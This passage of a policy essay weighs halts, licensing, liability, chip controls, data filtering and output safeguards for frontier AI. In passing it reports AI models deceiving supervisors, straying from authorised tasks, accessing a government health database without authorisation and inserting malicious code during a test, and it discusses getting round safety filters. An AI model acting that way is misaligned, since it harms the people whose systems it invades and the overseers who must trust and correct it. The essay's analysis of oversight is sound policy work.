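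The treaty avoids part of this problem because it also counts the operations used in reinforcement learning. Its ceiling is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶, so it would probably have stopped Anthropic's leading models. The greater difficulty is that methods keep improving. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be powerful enough to be dangerous.

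Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models and that the strongest may have used more compute. Nesov guesses that matching Fable 5.0, one of those stronger models, would still take about 10²⁶ operations with the latest methods. If so, a hidden cluster of sixteen H100s would need about 400 years, but if methods improved sixfold each year, after three years it would need less than two years. A limit on compute can therefore work well at first and then fail quickly, unless governments lower it repeatedly or slow the improvement in methods.

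Kaplan proposes assessing finished models instead, by testing what they can do, whether they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributed to developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. Kaplan's company, Anthropic, has an interest in limits that let it keep training, but these tests measure danger more directly than a compute threshold does. However, a finished model can be tested only after the training that the treaty is meant to prevent. Governments could use a compute threshold to decide which projects need scrutiny, and tests during training to decide which may continue.

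### Bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill that would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also impose a pause on the most advanced AI systems below that level until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules and a review process in place. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

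*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence much more broadly than the treaty does. The treaty covers AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Sanders and Casar also include any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call that artificial general intelligence. The definition might even cover today's leading models, depending on how a court interpreted "broad range".

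The bill's definition of superintelligence matters because the new department would supervise the destruction of any system that met it. If a court decided that an existing model met the definition, the bill would no longer leave existing systems in use. The bill's summary lists no exceptions, even for medical research, whereas the treaty would explicitly allow existing models and many specialised applications. Congress could fix much of this by narrowing the definition and naming the uses it wanted to protect.

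The pause is easier to defend than the ban because it ends when the regulator is ready. But it has no deadline, so a government could extend it indefinitely by failing to fund or staff the regulator. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won control, but President Trump favours rapid development and could veto it.

The British bill that Perrigo describes also seeks to ban superintelligent AI. On its own, it would do little to stop development in the United States or China. The American bill has the same weakness to a lesser degree, and its sponsors would make it official US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, backed by export controls.

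### The lawsuit against five AI companies

Four nonprofits are trying to halt development without a new law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

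In the suit, the nonprofits argue that the companies broke California's Unfair Competition Law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property, such as computer systems. They say they have had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or build better successors. When the article appeared, a day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

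Much of the evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The other evidence consists of recent incidents, including one in which an AI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database.

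These statements make it hard for the companies to dismiss the danger as fantasy, but they don't establish that stopping five companies would prevent it. An order from a Californian court would leave Chinese developers free to continue, and Scher and colleagues estimate that they could catch up in about six months. The judge would also have to distinguish a dangerous new model from a routine update, with no specialised agency to monitor compliance. A narrower order, for example against a particular unsafe practice, would be easier to enforce and justify.

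### Free speech and research bans in the United States

Restricting AI research in the United States would raise a constitutional problem that limiting chips would mostly avoid, because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech, including the publication of scientific ideas. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) analyses how courts might treat a licensing system for AI models and a law classifying dangerous AI research as secret. Scher also helped draft the treaty.

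Mark and Scher expect licensing to survive a First Amendment challenge. They think the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, and that courts would probably allow a licensing procedure with adequate safeguards even if it affected protected speech. Congress would have to pass a new law to give an agency the power to require licenses.

Classifying research would be much harder to defend because it is a "prior restraint", meaning that the government blocks speech before it occurs. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. To justify one, the government would have to show that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Extinction would be irreparable, but a paper describing a more efficient training method might contribute to it only years later and in combination with many other advances.

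The law on software is less settled. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a government licence to publish his encryption program. A district court agreed that the rule restricted his speech. The appeals court declined to treat the code's machine-readable form as speech. That form instructs a computer rather than communicating with people. The Supreme Court never heard the case, and the rulings in it do not bind other courts.

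The US government classifies some nuclear research under the Atomic Energy Act, even when private scientists carry it out. Mark and Scher consider this a reasonable precedent for AI, but the draft treaty would go further than classification by prohibiting some AI research. Signing the treaty would not solve the constitutional problem, because a treaty cannot override the First Amendment.

Voluntary secrecy is a less restrictive option, and it has worked at least once. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues withheld results that could have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. One unpublished paper indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had made faulty measurements and concluded that it would not, so they relied on heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. But Szilard and his colleagues feared a common enemy, whereas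 AI companies compete with one another and earn money from better methods, so they have less reason to hold back.

### Which parts of a halt are hardest to justify

The research ban is the hardest part to defend as necessary, because limits on compute might achieve much of the same effect. Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and that this is a reason to restrict it. In the model above, a treaty that cut research compute to a hundredth of its present level would slow progress to about 13% of its former speed. A hundredfold improvement in efficiency, which would otherwise take 2.6 years, would then take about 20 years.

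That estimate is optimistic because existing AI models would remain in use and could do research too. If they multiplied the available research labour by ten, the same improvement would take less than six years. To prevent this, a government could prohibit the large-scale use of AI for AI research on monitored chips. This would interfere with companies' work but not with what people may think, discuss or publish. A broader ban would be easier to justify if researchers began making large advances with very little compute. The transformer, for example, improved efficiency about sevenfold on its own.

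The treaty is also stricter with violators than it needs to be. Under it, anyone who develops AI without authorisation and exceeds the treaty's limits is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The presumption would apply equally to a university that misreported a medium-sized training run and to a secret military project, and Article XII could expose both to force. Letting an accused developer rebut the presumption before an independent panel would add little risk, provided that its chips stayed off during the hearing.

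The halt's open-ended duration is harder to judge. It could outlast its justification, because the United States and China would both have to agree to end it. A review every few years, with a duty to publish the evidence for continuing, would reduce this risk without weakening the halt in the meantime. Governments could instead let the halt lapse unless they renewed it, but then a single veto could end it while the danger remained.

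## Licensing, inspection and control of chips

Licensing could replace a halt if a regulator refused dangerous projects and approved the rest. The regulator would need to see a model early enough to stop it and have evidence that did not come only from its developer.

Anthropic's chief executive outlined such a system at the end of November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei (2026) proposes a law to make companies slow down, but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and because AI promises large benefits, for example in medicine.

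*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals from members of Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. None had passed by early December.

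### One model's path through Amodei's system

If an American company expected a new model to be much better at AI research than its current one, Amodei's plan would require the company to assess the risks when training began and again when its own staff started using the model. Assessing the risks before release matters because even an unreleased model can act outside its developer's control, and thieves can copy its weights.

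The company's own assessment would be weak evidence because the company has a financial interest in the result. Amodei conceded in September that Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Government agencies, or organisations they license, would therefore test the model too. Other evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors do. A visiting tester sees the version that the company provides, while an evaluator inside can also ask engineers about a failed test left out of the report.

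Suppose the evaluators find that the model sometimes deceives its supervisors. The government could block further training, internal use or release if it followed a defined administrative process and judged the risk to the public unacceptable. A confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers set a much higher threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would have let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The government probably could not have blocked the deceptive model under that bill, because deception in a test, though a warning sign, does not show that a disaster is imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued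 that the draft might even have made it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release.

If the model passed, the company would still have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for any model significantly more capable than earlier ones, and would let a qualified agency extend it substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor and people no longer understand or take part in the process.

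### How much time the wait would buy

The wait would delay the company by less than its full length, because the staff and the older models would keep working in the meantime. As a simplified model,

time lost = length of wait × (1 − old research speed / new research speed)

If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, a 75-day wait delays the company's research by 25 days. If it would triple the speed, the same wait causes a 50-day delay. The rule therefore has little effect while AI contributes little to research, and a larger effect as the danger it is meant to prevent gets closer.

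The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives a more detailed estimate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version would apply only to significantly better models, so a company might avoid the wait by introducing a series of upgrades that each fell just short of that threshold. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that had gone through a wait.

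Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. The company has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this longer delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait would push back the two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept to it as AI took over the research.

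For comparison, a developer that lost 90% of its compute in an attack would be set back about 1.3 years if the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year. The waiting period is much milder than such an attack but also much less effective, so it cannot replace a halt. The power to block models might be able to replace one, because a regulator could refuse a model for as long as the danger lasted.

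### What the three bills could stop

| Proposal | What the government could stop | When | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Training, internal use or release | From the start of training | Company assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators |
| FRONTIER Act | Models it considers dangerous | When it has grounds to intervene; no licence needed | Independent verification organisations |
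| MONITOR Act | Any advanced model without approval | Before release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Models that fail federal standards, and excessively fast growth in capabilities | Before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the company |

The main difference between a licence and a power to block is that a model needing a licence can't go ahead if the regulator does nothing, while a model the regulator can only block does go ahead. An understaffed agency would therefore hold up safe models under MONITOR, which requires approval, and let dangerous ones through under FRONTIER, which gives the regulator a power to block. FRONTIER also has no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have less to judge a model against.

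MONITOR's approval comes late for models that automate AI research, because they do so inside the company, perhaps months before anyone applies to release them. Hashim and colleagues explain that the SAFE AI draft would cover this case by letting CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and a specified level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research.

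The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. If methods improved sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about fifteenfold in that time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes that authority as one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". So for the first 18 months, the government might have to wait until a danger was obvious before acting.

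In the meantime, developers face state laws and pressure from the White House. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In June President Trump ordered federal agencies to offer voluntary reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call (2026). The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would largely put the administration's existing practice into law.

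All these systems depend on tests that may not be good enough. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's similar blueprint for federal law, points out that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. Lifland expects disputes over which models to block, but would still give the government the power to block them, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

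To slow the field as a whole, Lifland would instead cap the compute that companies spend on AI research, which is easier to measure than danger. Amodei considered that option in September but now prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that this approach rewards companies for making models safer. The choice depends on how much one trusts the tests. If evaluators can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, a cap on compute holds back safe research needlessly. If they can't, the regulator has to choose between approving models on weak evidence and refusing every powerful one, which would in effect be a halt.

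### Liability after the damage

Liability makes a company pay for harm its model causes. It gives developers a reason to fix dangers that no regulator has thought of, and it doesn't require anyone to approve a model beforehand. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an agent broke into people's computers, this could spare them from having to prove exactly what the developer did wrong. A House Democrat's separate draft would also make it easier for injured people to sue, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

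Liability works badly for the largest dangers because no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a model carries a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so society would gain from precautions costing up to that amount. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $10 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that. If the harm is human extinction, nobody will be left to sue. Amodei and Mowshowitz both conclude that liability has to accompany regulation.

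Liability also works poorly for near misses. The agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a public project during the AISI exercise did no harm, so there would be little to claim in court. A duty to report incidents would still bring the case to a regulator's attention.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A company has already withheld a model for the kind of reason a regulator might. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

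The restriction was narrow. OpenAI's existing models stayed in service, and in November the company released another, GPT-6.2 Astra. By OpenAI's account, it scored about the same on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, which was already in use. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra therefore seems to have kept standards from slipping, while users waited a month or two longer for a new model. A halt or an attack on OpenAI's data centres would also have kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, but with far more disruption.

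One case can show that a developer is able to find a fault before release and act on it, but not how often developers do so, because the public rarely learns that a company has released a model a stricter examiner would have withheld. OpenAI also chose the tests and set the standard. Deciding not to release a model does not in itself prevent staff from using it.

OpenAI has disclosed that it also paused training of its most capable models in September. Its leaders now favour shared limits on capabilities but, as Parekh notes, they propose no government role and no enforcement. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, but this and its other voluntary measures are experiments that it can end. A legal power to block a faulty model would matter most when the company behind it was short of money or about to lose its lead.

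### Tracking and inspecting chips

Control over chips can restrict developers in other countries, whom an American licence does not bind. Export rules such as the one BIS issued in November depend on knowing where chips go after the sale. In early December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed, though even an accurate count becomes outdated once someone moves the chips.

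Engineers can check a chip's location from a distance by timing a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

greatest possible distance in km = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shanghai, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow answer does not establish where the chip is, because ordinary networks add delays. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's key and answers from another machine, and it does not identify who is renting the chip.

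Inspectors can check a chip register in person without examining every chip. Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips at one site, and the owner has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If one is missing, they know that chips have left the site, but not where they went. Cameras, seals and records of electricity use can help inspectors monitor the site between visits.

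Location checks need little new technology. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had built optional software that uses signal delays to estimate where a customer's chips are. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require some form of location check for exported advanced chips. It is one of three chip bills Amodei wants Congress to pass, according to Mowshowitz.

### Disabling chips remotely

Remote disabling could work in two ways. The manufacturer or a government could send a command that switches the chip off, but an owner could block the command by cutting the chip's connection. Alternatively, the chip could need a new licence every month, for example, and stop working without one, so cutting the connection would eventually disable it. Licences are much harder for a violator to evade, but more dangerous for a hospital whose connection fails or whose government has a dispute with the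 one issuing them.

This technology is much less mature than location checks. An owner with a good laboratory can physically attack a chip to disable the mechanism or extract its keys, and chips already in use would need replacing unless an update could add the feature securely. In August 2025 Nvidia publicly rejected built-in kill switches, arguing that they would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but the danger is real, because anyone who stole the keys for issuing licences could shut down much of the world's AI at once, including systems unrelated to the original danger.

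The AI Kill Switch Act, from a Democrat and a Republican in the House, avoids some of these problems because it applies to models. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Such a switch affects one model and leaves the data centre running for everyone else. Control of the chips would still help if a model were stolen or its developer refused to use the switch, because the switch would do nothing in those cases.

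Tracking chips and controlling them remotely also create risks. A register of chip locations would show an enemy which buildings to attack, and records of how people used the chips could reveal a company's research or a journalist's sources. A government able to switch chips off could use the power against critics, or to extract concessions from an ally in a trade dispute. Foreign buyers who feared this might choose chips from a country that offered no such controls, and the government would lose the influence it was trying to gain.

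Some of these risks are avoidable. Location checks can report which country a chip is in without revealing its exact address, and a licence system can require several independent bodies to agree before withholding a renewal. If such a system worked, it could take away as much computing power as a bombing raid without killing anyone, so the raid would fail the necessity test. However, neither the system nor a raid can recall copies of a model that already run on a few unmonitored chips.

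### Whether the rules are too weak

Some critics think even strict licensing is wrong in principle for a danger that could be irreversible. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. On this view, Amodei's proposals would slow the car to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Lifland is less dismissive of the plan but thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States sought an agreement with China.

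Defenders of licensing can reply that a regulator can also halt development, by refusing every model that might be catastrophic. Whether it would do so depends on who bears the burden of proof. If developers had to show that a model was safe, the most powerful projects would wait for years, given the present state of testing. If the government had to show imminent danger, as in Anthropic's October draft, it would probably act too late. Against irreversible dangers, only requiring developers to prove safety would be nearly as effective as a halt, and the requirement would have to apply before training or internal use.

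The reply is less convincing for developers outside the regulator's reach. Parekh reports Amodei's observation that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. A wait of 60 to 90 days fits within that lead, but a refusal lasting several years does not. Amodei proposes tighter export controls to preserve the lead, along with talks between the two governments. These measures may be enough if a year or so of extra care makes AI safe. If Lifland is right about the time needed, American licensing can only be a first step, and the United States and China would have to agree on equivalent limits.

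### Whether the rules protect large firms

Other critics worry that the rules will entrench the companies they are supposed to restrain. Audits don't cost proportionally less for smaller firms. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it adds 2% to a budget of $1 billion but 40% to one of $50 million. Large companies also have the lawyers and technical staff to influence the standards. Hashim thought Anthropic's October draft served its business interests. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's later proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

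Legislators have tried to avoid this by exempting smaller firms. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered only developers that spend heavily on AI research. A supporter quoted in a press release from the bill's sponsor, Representative Obernolte, said this would spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. Amodei's plan likewise applies only to companies at or near the frontier. But an exemption based on spending will become riskier as dangerous models become cheaper to train. It would be safer to base the duties on what a model can do and to pay for a small developer's first tests with public money.

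A halt could entrench the leading companies even more than licensing would. They would keep selling the best existing models, and no newcomer could lawfully train a better one. Under a licensing system, a rival could get permission to train one if the regulator treated its application fairly.

For the same reason, it matters who pays the evaluators. Anthropic's October draft would have let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient, and a large developer has more contracts to offer. The regulator could remove much of this incentive by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the evaluators itself.

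## Safer design and stronger defences

A regulator can approve a powerful model only if its developer has some way of making it safe. Developers have four main ways to do this while leaving most uses open: leave dangerous material out of the training data, block dangerous answers, reserve the unrestricted version for users they have vetted, or build a system that lacks the dangerous abilities. Governments and companies can also build resilience, so that attacks and accidents do less damage. If one of these measures works as well as a ban, the ban fails the necessity test.

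### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A language model learns little about a subject that its training text never covers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers could use this to keep a model ignorant of biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on all the text. For the others, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. The strict filter discarded all flagged documents, about 8% of the total in the main phase of training. In a gentler version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final phase and restored those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

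O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of the filtering with a public multiple-choice exam on facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapons maker would need. The unfiltered model answered about half the questions correctly, while guessing would get a quarter right. The filtered models scored far lower than the unfiltered one, and the researchers saw no decline in their unrelated abilities.

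They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

That is a big improvement, but the attack was cheap. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the longest attack used

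6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A single H100 chip running at half its maximum speed could do this in about seven hours, so a lack of compute would not stop someone who wanted to continue for much longer. The difficulty of finding enough of the right text might stop a novice, but probably not a government laboratory.

Filtering also failed when O'Brien and colleagues included the missing information with the question, as a search tool might, because the models could then use it. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped prevent this. No combination of safeguards they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

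There is some evidence that filtering works better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because the models they could train were too small to be dangerous. When they filtered out individual tokens, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with one thirtieth of the compute. The filtered models did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The trend is encouraging but unproven for leading models, which are far larger than any of these.

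The choice of medicine also shows what a careless filter could take away, since medical advice is one of the main benefits people want from AI. Filtering suits specialised knowledge that few people need, but it is much less suited to cybersecurity, because a model that can find and repair software flaws has most of the knowledge it needs to exploit them.

### Blocking dangerous answers

Output safeguards leave the knowledge in the model but stop users from accessing it. Anthropic's June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains that when someone asks Fable 5 about certain sensitive topics, a weaker model answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests.

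Such mistakes are hard to avoid when real attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million biology questions come from people planning an attack, and that a filter blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It would stop 99 dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones. In August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If every block removed had been a mistake, the same cut in this example would leave about 15,000 harmless questions blocked. Anthropic continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, so some researchers who study dangerous viruses in order to stop them still lost access.

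The summer of 2026 also allowed a direct comparison of a filter with a harsher measure. The US government imposed export controls because of a technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards, and the model went offline about a week after its launch. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, points out that the shutdown could hurt defenders, who use the same tools as attackers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both back by 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. A temporary shutdown may have been reasonable while engineers were building the classifier, but continuing it afterwards would have been hard to defend as necessary.

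The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and attackers can invent others or keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A company that watches for repeated blocked requests can close the account long before then, so filters work much better with monitoring. In September Anthropic said it had blocked misuse that could have supported biological weapons, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026). That suggests such systems catch some serious cases, although outsiders don't know how many they miss.

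### One model in two forms

Vetted access can give specialists back the capabilities that filters block. In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model and a price. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programmes (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

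This arrangement is much less restrictive than withholding the model. Ordinary users lose access only to sensitive topics, which approved specialists can still work on. It mainly burdens people who have a good reason to ask about those topics but no organisation to vouch for them, such as independent security researchers. Small laboratories may also find it harder than large ones to prove their credentials.

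How well vetting works depends on whether every approved organisation controls its staff and passwords and whether Anthropic keeps the weights secret. The two products share one model, so a thief who copied the weights could run it without the filters that make Fable 5.2 suitable for the public.

### Narrow and non-agentic AI

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as predicting the shape of a protein or steering a car. A system that has learned only about proteins cannot break into a bank's computers, so a government could allow it while banning more general models. But one narrow system cannot replace a general assistant, and building a separate system for each purpose costs more.

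Narrow systems can still be dangerous within their field. A model of viral genes might help design a vaccine or a more harmful virus. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes how developers have responded to this risk by filtering training data. The data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes many viral proteins. Researchers had previously found that further training on the missing genomes improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities, so further training can undermine filtering in narrow models, as it can in general ones.

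Non-agentic AI answers questions but, unlike an agent, does not run programs, send messages or otherwise act. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and would estimate how likely statements are to be true. It could also check AI agents by estimating whether their proposed actions would cause harm.

The proposal addresses loss of control, because a system that never acts has fewer ways to escape supervision. It does less about misuse, since a correct answer about weapons is dangerous whatever its source. The separation between answering and acting is also fragile. A user can write a short program that carries out the system's answers and reports the results back to it, which turns it into a kind of agent. Companies have a strong incentive to do this because customers want systems that can do work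 as well as answer questions.

### Building resilience

Resilience can reduce harm even from a model whose developer took no precautions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on every developer making its models safe or on keeping models away from people who would misuse them. They would keep alignment as one defence among several.

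They also expect AI to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change, which would leave time to prepare. AI executives who promise a century of progress in a few years, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, think superintelligence would overcome these obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues point to their own tests, in which expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The tests help show what those agents could do at the time, but they are weak evidence of how long the limitation will last.

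Slow organisations also make resilience harder to build. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI may take just as long to replace its insecure computers, while a criminal group can use a new model the day it comes out. When organisations adopt AI quickly, safety can lag behind. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than people can protect it against the risks.

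In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper published in July, Jackson (2026) argues that countries and companies should build resilience out of self-interest. Jackson draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with tightly linked parts. Small failures in these systems can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the tight links leave operators no time to intervene. AI agents act quickly and unpredictably inside systems that are already complex, so Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" even where people try to prevent them.

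On this view, a country should aim for the largest benefit from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse, and being first matters less. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to each of two countries. The first loses 30 of that each year to accidents. The second starts three years later but loses only 10 a year. If t is the number of years since the first country started, their totals are 70t and 90(t − 3), so the second country overtakes the first after 13.5 years. Jackson's argument gives governments a reason to invest in safety without waiting for a treaty. However, it covers only the futures between abundance and extinction, because a country must survive to overtake another.

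Resilience consists of many ordinary precautions, such as offline backups and power grids that staff can operate by hand. For biological threats, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, tracing an attack to its source and preparing the response. DNA screening is especially useful alongside data filtering because it can stop someone who learned the necessary biology from an unfiltered model or a textbook.

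### Advancing defensive technology first

A related policy, often called differential technological development, is to speed up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous ones. Anthropic followed this pattern in June, when it released Mythos 5 first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, a programme in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic says its models had already helped participants secure critically important software. The head start lets engineers repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model, though a repair protects only the computers where someone has installed it.

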